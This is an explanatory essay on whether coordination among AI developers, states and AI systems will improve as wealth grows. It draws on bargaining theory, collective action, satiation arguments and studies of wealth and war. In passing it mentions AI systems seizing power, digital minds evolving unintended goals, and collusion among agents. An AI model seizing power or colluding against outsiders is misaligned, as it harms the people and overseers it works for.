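# Will coordination among advanced AI actors improve or deteriorate in the long run?

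## What would it mean for coordination to improve?

In economics and political science, coordination means that actors adjust their behavior to one another so that they avoid an outcome they would all like less. Drivers coordinate when they all drive on the same side of the road. States coordinated when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In a world transformed by advanced AI, the actors that matter most are likely to be the companies that build the most capable systems (currently including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), the states that regulate those systems and arm themselves with them, and the AI systems themselves, to the extent that people let them negotiate, trade or fight on someone's behalf.

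*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) lists cooperation and conflict between powerful actors among five areas where AI could have effects that last a century or more, and gives reasons to think AI could make cooperation easier or harder. AI could supply new tools for negotiation, but it could also supply new weapons and speed up military decisions so much that mistakes become more likely.

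Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) gives two arguments for optimism, one about selfish preferences and one about non-selfish preferences. Selfish preferences are about one's own consumption, safety, power or standing, and conflicts between them may weaken as everyone grows richer. Non-selfish preferences are moral, political or religious views about how the world should be, and these may converge as people learn more. They are not necessarily good, since they include the wish to impose one faith on the whole planet. Most actors have both kinds of preference. For example, a government may want a military lead for its own safety and also want other countries to become democracies.

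### Collective action problems

Much of what goes wrong between actors is a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off if everyone does it. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi gives the example of a pasture shared by a hundred herders, who each take 1 percent of the grass. If one herder doubles that share, the extra grass feeds only that herder's cattle, while all hundred share the loss. Every herder therefore has a reason to double their share, and if they all do, no grass is left to grow back.

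Contributions to a common good have the same structure. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an individual who reasons that if the supply is inadequate, paying will not make it adequate, and if it is adequate, they get it without paying. Suppose five AI developers would each accept six more months of safety testing if the other four did the same, but each expects to lose its customers if it waits alone. All five release early, though each would have preferred that they all wait.

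In the classic treatment, *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act in their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward to those who contribute. Members of small groups may provide some of the common good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the largest member tends to contribute a disproportionate share. Olson's most pessimistic result concerns groups of millions, such as farmers and wage earners, so it does not apply directly to the leading AI developers and the major AI powers, which are few.

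### Conflict as a failed bargain

War and other destructive conflicts are a second way to miss an outcome that everyone prefers. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) notes that both sides always lose something by fighting, so they would do better to agree on the result beforehand. Powell (2006) makes the same point with a pie that two sides want to divide. Fighting usually destroys some of the pie, so some division of the whole pie would have given each side more.

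For example, suppose two actors dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it and loses 10 either way, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each. Both therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40. These splits, which lie between 40/60 and 60/40, make up the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that every party prefers to a fight. The range is 20 wide, which equals the combined losses that fighting would cause.

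If the prize is worth 1, side A would win a conflict with probability p, and the conflict would cost the sides c_A and c_B, then both prefer a settlement that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B. A stronger side gets more, but the range stays equally wide. If A has an 80 percent chance of winning and each side's costs are 10 percent of the prize, A would accept any share above 70 percent and B would concede any share below 90 percent.

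Fearon's argument for this needs three assumptions. First, there must be some true probability that one side would win. Second, the parties must not enjoy gambling. If they dislike risk, the range of deals they both prefer to fighting widens, and it exists even when fighting is free. Third, the prize must be divisible. Rivals can't divide a throne, but they can usually add money or concessions on other issues until some intermediate deal becomes possible.

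Some wars start because leaders are irrational or because the costs fall on other people. Fearon sets both cases aside, though neither is rare. For rational actors who bear their own costs, he finds two main explanations for war. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misstate it. The other is that one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal later (a commitment problem). Private information can prevent the sides from finding any deal in the range. If both sides in the example are certain of victory, each will refuse anything below 90, so no split of 100 satisfies both.

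### A future that nobody chose

Failures of this kind can add up. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The term does not imply that the outcome is good or bad. It excludes competition that people set up on purpose, as in markets and elections. It also excludes a compromise that leaves every party partly dissatisfied if the outcome lay within the dominant actors' initial bargaining range, because Assadi counts such an outcome as one they chose.

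Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger, and when their growth brought them into conflict with foragers over land, they tended to win. Foragers had to move, die or take up farming. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake because no one decided on it.

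This case shows that competition alone can remake human life on the largest scale, but not how likely that is to happen again. Assadi presents the story of territorial competition as a plausible reading of the evidence, and he concedes in the Hear This Idea interview that no early farmers left written accounts saying that farming was unwelcome but their best option at the margin. Stone Age people also had no means of coordinating across a continent, whereas modern states do.

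In a repeat involving AI, digital minds might do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. Their owners would copy the ones that perform best and modify the rest. After many rounds, the surviving minds would have goals that nobody intended at the beginning, even though each owner was only buying the better product.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such an outcome:

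- **World government.** A single authority with a monopoly on legitimate force could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but lead somewhere unwanted.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate powers could jointly hold back from those practices, with no ruler above them.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** If attack could not succeed, each community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked.

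Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, achieved multilateral coordination on a small scale, in a case that Assadi takes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day. A fisher who found someone else in the day's spot had good reason to object, so the rule needed no outside police. The rule suited the fishers even though they wanted the same fish and had not come to care about one another's catch.

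None of the three conditions guarantees a chosen future. A world government might ignore the problem, or last a million years and then break up into competing successors. But Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future if all three are absent.

### A floor under the probability

That claim yields a lower bound. The chance of an evolutionary future cannot be smaller than the chance that all three conditions fail, and Assadi writes the latter as a product:

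P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi offers no estimates of his own. With invented figures of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the floor is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the failure of coordination becomes half as likely, 0.6 drops to 0.3 and the floor halves to 0.105. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and stays in control for long enough. To allow for extinction or a seizure of power by AI systems, Assadi multiplies by the chance that neither comes first. If that chance were 0.9, also an invented figure, 0.21 would become about 0.19.

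The formula is most useful for showing what a confident optimist has to believe. To push the floor below 1 percent, someone must either be nearly certain of one condition or assign each of the three, in turn, a probability of about 80 percent, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The formula is less useful for measuring progress, because halving the floor need not halve the risk itself. It also treats strong coordination as either present or absent, while real coordination comes in degrees and covers only some issues. A treaty that ends one arms race for thirty years would be a large improvement by most standards but might not change Assadi's middle term at all.

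### Two routes to better coordination

Actors who want different things may get better at bargaining. They might learn to share information they now have to hide, or make promises they cannot later break. Alanya is a success of this sort, and nobody's preferences had to change.

Alternatively, preferences may grow more alike. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each want to educate the public by handing out political literature. Neither is selfish, but they will not share a printing press because each thinks the other's pamphlets do harm. Two socialists would pool their money and, if printing is cheaper in bulk, distribute more than the socialist and the conservative could separately. Assadi also treats the argument from wealth as a case of preferences growing more alike, but it fits awkwardly because two rich rivals may each still want everything for themselves. Their wealth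 means that a fight now risks a great deal for a gain that matters little to them. In Fearon's terms, that raises the cost of fighting relative to the stakes and widens the bargaining range.

Assadi argues that the collective action problem disappears at the limit of convergence. The problem exists because an actor's private benefit differs from the benefit to the group. If every herder cared about the others' cattle as much as their own, each would take the full harm of overgrazing into account, and no one would gain by causing it. Assadi cites Olson in support because Olson largely left philanthropic and religious organisations out of his theory.

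That is Assadi's inference, but Olson was more pessimistic. He concluded that large groups would fail to act even if their members agreed perfectly on the goal and the means. The two views are compatible because they rely on different meanings of "shared goal". Farmers who all want higher prices have a common interest, but each wants the higher income personally and wants the others to cut production, so their agreement doesn't solve the problem. Assadi's inference requires much stronger agreement, in which actors value the result equally no matter who benefits or who makes the sacrifices.

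Olson doubted that even this would be enough in a large group. He thought a selfless farmer would not cut production if the effect on prices was too small for anyone to notice. But a cut that brings a million other farmers one cent each brings them $10,000 in total, and a farmer who valued their income as much as his own would count that total. Olson's objection holds for people who treat imperceptible benefits as zero, as most people probably do. It hardly arises among a handful of AI developers or great powers, because each one's conduct visibly affects the others.

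Assadi acknowledges that actors with identical preferences can still fail to share information or oversee joint work, perhaps seriously enough to leave the future uncoordinated. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls this miscoordination, where agents with shared objectives fail to cooperate, and distinguishes it from conflict, where their interests diverge. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats miscoordination as more tractable because common standards and good error handling can reduce it, whereas conflict follows from the agents' goals. If that is right, convergence would replace a hard problem with an easier one, provided that someone notices the errors in time.

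### What would count as better or worse

Improved coordination would mean fewer damaging conflicts, more agreements that the parties keep, and fewer races that the participants themselves would rather stop. The opposite trends would indicate deterioration. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that actors who cannot coordinate must spend part of their resources on staying competitive, militarily and economically, or lose out to those who do. If that share keeps rising, coordination is deteriorating even if the actors remain at peace.

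Each sign can mislead. Conflicts may become rare because one actor has grown so strong that the others give in. Such outcomes still fall within the bargaining range, because a side that is certain to lose will settle for almost nothing to avoid a fight. Signed agreements are weak evidence of coordination until someone has had a reason to cheat. A race is unwanted only if the participants would accept an offer of a joint slowdown, and outsiders can seldom observe whether they would.

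Successful coordination can also harm people outside the agreement. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a third kind of failure, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes it as successful coordination with socially or legally undesirable results. Developers could solve a collective action problem among themselves by agreeing to test their models for longer or by agreeing to keep prices high, but their customers would welcome only the first agreement.

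## Does growing wealth make selfish conflicts less worth fighting?

Most people get less out of each extra unit of money the more they already have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Assadi's first argument for optimism, that selfish conflicts weaken as everyone grows richer, depends on this.

Spelled out, the argument in Assadi runs as follows.

1. Wealth per head will grow enormously, through a sudden jump in growth rates or a long continuation of present ones.
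2. The benefit of extra wealth shrinks quickly as the people who make decisions get richer.
3. Refusing to bargain carries a substantial risk, and wealth does not offset it.
4. Therefore, as wealth grows, actors will prefer a wider array of bargains to a fight.

Assadi credits the idea to Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technology, and the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Assadi takes the clearest short statement of it from Ben Garfinkel, who supervised the paper.

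### Larger spoils and greater satisfaction

In "Growth and Civil War" (2023), which Assadi quotes, Garfinkel notes that prosperity has two opposing effects. It leaves more to steal, but it also makes stolen wealth less valuable to the attacker, who is already richer. Garfinkel argues from empirical evidence that the value of extra wealth falls fast enough for the second effect to outweigh the first. Blattman and Miguel report in *Civil War* that poor countries have more civil wars, though this falling value is only one possible reason.

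A utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth w, shows what "fast enough" means. Suppose two neighbors each own w, and one of them can double its wealth by seizing everything the other has. The prize grows in step with the neighbors' wealth. The attacker gains u(2w) − u(w), and the size of that gain depends on the function:

- With u = −1/w, the gain is 1/w − 1/(2w) = 1/(2w). It falls from 0.5 at w = 1 to 0.005 at w = 100.
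- With u = ln w, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69, at every level of wealth.
- With u = 2√w, the gain is about 0.83√w. It rises from 0.83 at w = 1 to 8.3 at w = 100.

Suppose fighting reduces the attacker's utility by 0.1 regardless of wealth. Under −1/w, attacking is worthwhile at w = 1 and breaks even at w = 5, but at w = 100 the utility lost by fighting is twenty times the utility gained. Under the logarithm, the net gain from attacking is the same at every level of wealth. Under the square root, it grows as the neighbors get richer. The square root also has diminishing marginal utility, so diminishing marginal utility alone doesn't guarantee that growing wealth makes conflict less worthwhile.

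All three functions belong to one family, in which marginal utility is proportional to w to the power −γ. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how sharply the curve bends. It is 2 for −1/w, 1 for the logarithm and 1/2 for the square root. The satisfaction effect is larger than the spoils effect when γ is above 1, and smaller when γ is below 1.

Assadi describes human utility as logarithmic or even flatter, but the logarithm is exactly the borderline case, where growth doesn't change the value of a fight. This is still true when the attacker might lose. If an attacker has an even chance of doubling or halving its wealth, the fight is worth exactly zero under logarithmic utility, so any cost deters it. But that cost deters a poor attacker as much as a rich one, so such an actor may be peaceful without growth making it more so.

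Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reports that most of the literature on attitudes to risk, including work on asset prices and labor supply, points to a γ above 1, the range in which growing wealth makes selfish conflicts less worth fighting. Those estimates come from people choosing among the incomes and investments that exist today. We can only guess whether γ would stay above 1 at a thousand times today's wealth.

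### Dividing a much larger pie

In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) gets a more optimistic result from the logarithm by changing when the actors decide. He asks how two parties should behave if they foresee that AI will multiply their combined resources a thousandfold. "Paretotopian" refers to futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

Suppose two parties with logarithmic utility each begin with half of a total wealth of 1. If the total grows by 50 percent and they split it evenly, each ends with 0.75 and gains ln 1.5, or 0.41, in utility. A party that grabs 90 percent instead gains 0.99, more than twice as much, and leaves the other with 0.15, far less than it had before. If the total grows to 1,000, an even split gives each party 500 and a utility gain of 6.9. Grabbing 90 percent raises that gain only to 7.5, and the other party still ends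 up 200 times richer than it began.

"Greed brings risk," Drexler says, and the same numbers can be used to measure it. Suppose an attempt to grab 90 percent might start a conflict that wipes out the growth and leaves both sides where they began. With 50 percent growth, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of conflict exceeds 59 percent. With thousandfold growth, an 8 percent chance is enough to make it a mistake. The extra utility from greed is 0.59 in both cases, but the greedy party has more to lose when growth is larger.

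This works only if the parties face the whole expansion as one decision. Drexler's 2024 article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, distinguishes a series of incremental choices from a single choice about a transformation. At 3.5 percent growth a year, roughly the historical rate Drexler gives, resources take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold and 12 years to grow by half. Leaders who look a decade ahead would therefore repeatedly see the small expansion, with its strong rewards for greed. Much faster growth would bring the large expansion within their horizon, but they would have to believe in it beforehand. Drexler thought in 2018 that serious policy discussion left no room for such prospects.

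After the split, when each party holds 500, seizing the other's share again offers a utility gain of 0.69, the same as at the start. The prospect of abundance may get the parties to sign a deal, but under logarithmic utility it doesn't stop them from reopening it later. Drexler's argument therefore works only if the commitment problem is solved or people satiate faster than the logarithm implies.

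Drexler's article gives some reason to expect that growing wealth makes selfish conflicts less worth fighting. A person with $100,000 a year would usually care far more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. A logarithmic utility function values these two doublings equally, but at least to people at today's levels of wealth, the second looks much less worth fighting over.

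### When the cost of fighting is death

A fixed cost of 0.1 is a convenient assumption, but the worst thing that can happen in a fight is that one dies and loses everything, including the wealth. That loss grows as life gets better. Aschenbrenner captures this by adding a constant ū to the utility function and counting death as zero. The value of life, measured in multiples of annual consumption c, is then

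ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is above 1, this multiple rises without limit as consumption grows. One of Aschenbrenner's simulations starts from a multiple of 4, which would describe a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. With γ = 2 and a starting consumption of 1, a multiple of 4 requires ū = 5. The multiple is then 5c − 1, so a person who consumes 100 times as much values a year of life at 499 times annual consumption.

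The table uses the same starting point for all three utility functions. It shows the gain from doubling one's wealth, as before, and the highest risk of death an actor would accept to get that gain.

| Utility (before adding the constant) | Gain at w = 1 | Gain at w = 100 | Acceptable risk of death at w = 1 | Acceptable risk of death at w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/w | 0.5 | 0.005 | 11% | 0.1% |
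| ln w | 0.69 | 0.69 | 15% | 7% |
| 2√w | 0.83 | 8.3 | 17% | 27% |

With logarithmic utility, an actor now does become more cautious as it grows richer, though slowly. With a utility of −1/w, its caution rises sharply. With square-root utility, it still becomes less cautious, because the value of the prize grows faster than the value of staying alive.

People in rich countries already place a high value on avoiding small risks of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

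Aschenbrenner's paper, which Assadi cites in its 2020 version, is about catastrophes such as nuclear war or runaway AI and does not model bargaining between rivals. In the model, consumption raises the risk of a catastrophe and spending on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, they move workers and scientists from consumption to safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) summarizes this central idea as "Safety is a luxury." With moderate parameters, the risk first rises and then falls. But if consumption creates danger much more effectively than safety work removes it, no amount of safety work prevents an eventual disaster.

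In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that the model treats policy on these risks as one collective decision for the whole world. A commenter on another copy of the discussion worries that competing nation-states could change the results. The newer versions of the paper still rely on a single planner. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that wealth increases "a planner's willingness to pay for safety." A model that assumes one decision-maker can't settle whether separate actors will coordinate.

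Satiation can still help when actors decide separately. Suppose each of five AI developers could double its own wealth by releasing an untested system, and each release adds a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Each developer's utility is 5 − 1/w, where w is its wealth, so one release lowers each developer's expected utility by about 0.05 through the added risk of death, and five releases lower it by about 0.25. Doubling its wealth raises a developer's utility by 1/(2w).

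- Below a wealth of about 2, the gain exceeds 0.25. The developers would all rather race than all hold back.
- Between about 2 and 10, the gain is less than 0.25 but more than 0.05. Each one releases, and all would have preferred that nobody did. This is a collective action problem.
- Above about 10, the gain is less than 0.05. Each developer holds back out of plain self-interest, with no agreement at all.

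In this example, growth first creates the collective action problem and then removes it. How wealthy the developers must become before it disappears depends heavily on the utility function. With logarithmic utility and the same starting value of life, they would keep releasing until their wealth reached roughly 10^28. Growth would then be no help in practice, and the developers would have to coordinate some other way.

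Leaders' attachment to their own comfortable lives discourages them from going to war only if they think they might die in it. Fearon set aside wars in which the losses fall on people other than the leaders who choose them, and AI could make such wars more common. For example, a government that fights with autonomous weapons over a distant shipping lane risks money and machines, and its leaders will fear for their own lives only if they expect the war to reach them.

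### Wealth for whom?

Average wealth can rise without making every actor satisfied. Garfinkel's two effects work against each other when neighbors grow rich together. When only one grows rich, the other has more to seize but is no more satisfied with what it has. Take an actor with wealth 1 and utility −1/w. Seizing half of an equally poor neighbor's wealth would raise its utility by 0.33. If the neighbor's wealth rises to 100, seizing half would raise it by 0.98. Poor actors may be too weak to try, but a poor state with nuclear weapons, or a group that AI has supplied with a cheap weapon, might be strong enough to demand a payment.

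A rich actor with a lot to lose would probably give in rather than fight. In the earlier example, the prize at w = 100 was worth 0.005 and a fight meant a loss of 0.1, so each side would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The bargaining range therefore covers every possible division. This is good for peace, but it also rewards whoever can most convincingly threaten to fight anyway. If both actors try this, they may end up in a fight neither wanted.

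Wealth per head may also stop growing. Assadi notes that if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income growth must eventually stop, and population growth could then push people back toward subsistence. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the modern age of plenty may be a brief interlude before such a return. Digital minds add to this concern because they could easily copy themselves. If total wealth and the number of minds with claims on it both grew a thousandfold, wealth per mind would stay the same, so the minds would be no closer to being satisfied.

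### Actors that never have enough

Assadi warns that the sharp bend in the utility curve is a fact about modern human psychology that could change. If it does, there is no reason to expect wealth to improve coordination. Even now, many of the actors that matter are not individual people. Shareholders who spread their money over hundreds of companies usually want each company to maximize its expected profit, so a company may behave as though twice the profit were twice as good. An AI system negotiating for the company would have the same aim if its owners told it to maximize returns. What the system does with great wealth depends on its training and instructions, and it need not tire of luxury as people do.

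An actor has a linear preference if twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it. Linear preferences don't make war inevitable. How easily two such actors can reach a deal as wealth grows depends on whether the losses from fighting grow too. In the earlier example, the prize was worth 100 and each side lost 10 by fighting, so the bargaining range was 20 wide. If the prize and the losses both grow a thousandfold, the range still covers a fifth of the prize. If the prize grows to 100,000 while the losses stay at 10, the range shrinks to 0.02% of the prize, and a small error about who would win could leave no deal that both sides accept.

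People could have linear selfish preferences too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives several examples that only advanced technology would make practical. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 happy copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to their own image. No one today can buy an extra thousand years of life, so current spending is weak evidence of how many people would want to. Some of the satiation economists observe may reflect a lack of anything good enough to buy.

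### Rank and relative power

Growth can't satisfy everyone's desire for positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. If every country doubles its army, none moves up the ranking. Social rank is also positional, as is having more galactic-scale art installations than a cosmic rival, another of Forethought's examples.

Drexler's partial answer is that abundance could end poverty without changing anyone's rank. In his 2018 talk's example, the billionaires build starships while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who fear losing their rank, but it offers nothing to those who want to rise, since someone else would have to fall. Drexler also concedes in his article that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic."

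States have a practical reason to care about rank, because a rival that pulls ahead may use its lead against them. In the relative-gains debate of the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists argued about how far this prevents cooperation. Joseph Grieco, a realist, proposed in 1988 that a state discounts its own gain from a deal if its partner gains more. If the state gains V and its partner gains W, the deal is worth V − k(W − V) to the state, where k measures how much the state cares about the gap.

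For example, suppose k is 2 and a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5. The deal is worth 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 to the first state, which rejects it. If both gains were a thousand times larger, the deal would be worth −1,000 to the first state, which would object even more strongly. But an even split is acceptable at any scale. This kind of concern with relative gains therefore rules out some deals but not all. The states still have to find a division that both regard as even, and they may disagree about what an AI model or a chip factory is worth to each of them.

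Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that turns down a good deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept theirs. His argument applies much less to two states that lead the rest in AI by a wide margin. Robert Powell argued the same year that relative gains matter when a partner could later turn them into military force and benefit from using it. Where states would lose too much in a war to consider one, they can safely cooperate even if the other side gains more.

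On Powell's view, much depends on how well states can defend themselves. Drexler agrees, and holds that countries could build defensive systems so effective that one actor's resources need not threaten another's security. If so, even a state that falls far behind could relax and enjoy its wealth. But Drexler asserts this possibility without working it out, and says that it needs further study. Until someone shows how to build such defenses, the satiation argument applies much better to disputes over consumption than to an arms race, because a government can have all the consumer goods its citizens want and still fear the country next door.

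### What the very rich want next

In a more hopeful version of the argument, people whose selfish wants are met turn to helping others. Suppose someone gets utility −1/s from spending s on themselves, and 0.0001 from each unit they give to a good cause. Another unit spent on themselves is worth about 1/s², which falls to 0.0001 at s = 100, so they spend the first 100 units on themselves and give away the rest. A person with wealth 100 gives nothing, and one with 10,000 gives 99 percent. As wealth grows, even someone with a very weak altruistic preference ends up giving away nearly all their money, as long as the value of each extra unit falls more slowly for giving than for selfish spending.

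Forethought accepts the logic but doubts the prediction, citing today's billionaires. Their combined wealth of around $16 trillion would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent real return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that return. Across the whole population, wealth correlates very little with the share that people give, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative.

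A single year's giving is a crude measure. Some billionaires plan to give later or in their wills, and much of their wealth is in shares that also give them control of a company. Still, they are so rich that another house or plane could not matter much to them. If extra consumption loses its value to them as quickly as the argument requires, many must want something other than consumption or charity, and control and rank are obvious candidates. Forethought treats the figures as weak evidence and still expects the altruistic share of spending to rise.

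The money might not go to things others welcome. Forethought points out that people spend extra wealth on whichever of their preferences are slowest to be satisfied, and these might be ideological or religious, or a linear desire for more copies of oneself. The person in the example above could spend the spare 9,900 on converting the planet to one faith, because the mathematics is the same whether or not the cause is good.

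Growing wealth changes what actors have to disagree about. Suppose Assadi's socialist and conservative each have wealth 100 and the preferences in the example. Both spend everything on themselves, so neither's politics harms the other. At wealth 10,000, they have no reason to fight over food or housing, but each has 9,900 to spend on a cause the other thinks harmful. As they grow richer, their chances of getting along depend more on whether they agree about values.

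## Have richer states fought less?

Richer states seem to have fought less over land, but they have kept fighting over how other countries behave. *To conquer or compel* (Gartzke and Rohner, 2010) uses a formal model to explain why. As a country develops, it can send forces farther from home but becomes less willing to fight over certain things. High-income states therefore fight less often to conquer territory or other tangible assets, and more often to make other governments adopt policies they prefer or to police shared spaces such as the high seas.

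*Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict* (Gartzke, 2023) reports that statistical tests long failed to connect a country's income per head with whether it fought other states, although poor countries clearly had more civil wars. If wealth reduces one kind of war and makes another easier, a test that counts all wars together may find no link to income.

### Land and policy

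In a farming economy, a ruler who seized a valley gained its crops and taxpayers. Gartzke argues that conquest is much less profitable in an economy that runs on finance and skilled work, because soldiers become expensive, occupied populations resent them, and raw materials are cheap enough to buy instead.

Policy disputes also leave more room for agreement, because several states can benefit from the same policy but only one can own an oil field. Gartzke gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq fought alone for Kuwait's oil and cash because allies would have wanted a share. The United States gathered 33 partners to restore Kuwait's borders, a result they could share without any of them getting less.

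Assadi's argument depends on satiation, where states give up conquest because their people no longer care much about extra wealth. In Gartzke's mechanism, people still care a great deal about wealth but have found that trade is a cheaper way to get it. Both explanations predict fewer wars over land, but they differ on what happens when a state can't buy what it wants, for example because a rival refuses to sell it advanced chips. A state that gave up conquest only because trade was cheaper might then reconsider, while a satiated state wouldn't much mind going without.

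*Prosperous pacifists* (Gartzke and Rohner, 2010) examines whose wealth prevents territorial conflict. Rich countries might be hard to conquer, or they might have little interest in conquering anyone. To test this, the study considered each state in a pair in turn as the possible attacker. Development discouraged conflict when the possible attacker was developed, but not when the possible target was. This fits either satiation or a preference for buying. It also means that a rich country can't count on its own wealth to protect it from a poorer neighbor.

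Gartzke's 2023 paper is about how many people die in battle. He used three datasets, covering militarized disputes from 1816 to 2000, wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths from 1900 to 2000, and smaller armed conflicts from 1946 to 2000. He measured development by income per head or, where that was missing, by energy use per head. Battle deaths fell as development rose in all three datasets, even when he compared only states that were already fighting.

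The opponents of rich states also lost fewer soldiers, which helps to rule out two other explanations. If rich states lost fewer soldiers only because their armies were deadlier, their enemies should have lost more. If it was only because they had replaced soldiers with machines, a poor country should have lost at least as many soldiers against a rich opponent as against a poor one. Gartzke concludes that rich states mostly fight over things that matter less to them. The result depends somewhat on the method. When he modeled the decision to fight separately from the number of deaths, development had no significant effect on deaths until he also accounted for population.

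Fighting less on average also doesn't rule out the worst wars. Gartzke argues that the developed powers fought the two world wars over who would decide how the international system worked, and that disagreements this large are rare. A dispute over who controls the most capable AI systems could be as large.

### The dangerous middle

*Violent Adolescence* (Boehmer and Sobek, 2005) examined all states between 1870 and 1992 and found that those at a middling level of development were the most likely to start and join militarized conflicts. This was true of conflicts over territory and of those that killed soldiers. The poorest states have the most to gain from new land but can't project much force. Richer states can project more force but have less use for land, so those in the middle have both the ability and a reason to fight for it.

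As a toy model, suppose development d runs from 0 to 1, a state's ability to attack equals d, and its appetite for land equals 1 − d. The risk of a war over land is their product, d(1 − d), which is 0.09 at d = 0.1, 0.25 at d = 0.5 and 0.09 again at d = 0.9. If every state also has an appetite of 0.3 for imposing its policies, the total risk at those three levels rises to 0.12, 0.40 and 0.36. The richest state's risk is then nearly as high as the middle one's, but three quarters of it comes from wars over policy.

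Growth that lifts poor states to middle income could therefore make war more likely before making it less likely. Gartzke suggests moving countries from poor to developed as quickly as possible, and AI might make that feasible if the gains reached poor countries.

But fast economic growth may make war more likely. Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth's Catalyzing Effect on War*, argue that strong, sustained growth makes leaders and the public more optimistic about using deadly force. In their analyses of single states and pairs of states, economic growth raised the likelihood of interstate war, while trade and democracy, including democracy in the surrounding region, lowered it.

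This finding doesn't contradict the evidence that rich states fight less over land, because being rich is different from growing fast. But it makes the effect of an AI boom on conflict harder to predict, because states would be both richer and faster-growing than ever. In Fearon's account, overconfidence on both sides can rule out any deal.

### Growing and shrinking prizes in the laboratory

Drexler expects rivals to behave better if they foresee a much larger total to share. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) tested a modest version of this idea with 296 students at Shandong University in China, who played in fixed pairs for 21 rounds. In each round, the pair had a sum of tokens to divide, and each player chose to keep the status quo or to challenge it. If neither challenged, they split the sum evenly. If either did, they lost a tenth of the sum and divided the rest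 in proportion to their strength, and each challenger lost a further 1 percent of the original sum.

One player, the established power, began with 80 percent of the strength and lost 3 percentage points each round, so by the last round it had 20 percent and the rising power had 80. In the first round, a challenge would give the established power 0.8 × 90 − 1 = 71 percent of the sum instead of 50, and leave the rising power with 18. A player gains from a challenge only with more than about 57 percent of the strength. Selfish players who reason correctly would therefore fight in the first eight rounds and the last eight, or 76 percent of the time, whether the sum was growing or shrinking.

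It made a difference to the students.

| Sum to divide | Rounds with conflict | Established powers that challenged in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens | 73.7% | 83.3% |
| Constant, at 20,000 tokens | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Growing, from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens | 58.4% | 56.0% |

Conflict was significantly less common when the sum grew than when it shrank. The difference between growing and constant sums was not statistically significant, but growth reduced the share of players who challenged at every profitable opportunity from 59 to 37 percent. Players still fought more than half the time when the sum was growing.

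Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to reciprocity. An established power that holds back now may hope that its rival will do the same later, when the rival is stronger. When the sum grew, the established power could profit from a challenge in eight rounds worth 108,000 tokens in total, while the rising power could do so in eight rounds worth 212,000. The established power therefore had less to gain from fighting and more to lose from revenge. Pairs that fought in the first round also fought more often afterward, in 78 percent of the later rounds compared with 38 percent for pairs that began peacefully.

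So the coming shift in power gave the stronger player a reason for restraint. Outside the laboratory, such a shift often gives the stronger side a reason to attack early, because a rising rival can't easily make a believable promise to hold back later. The students couldn't prevent the shift by attacking early, because a fight in one round did not change anyone's strength in the next.

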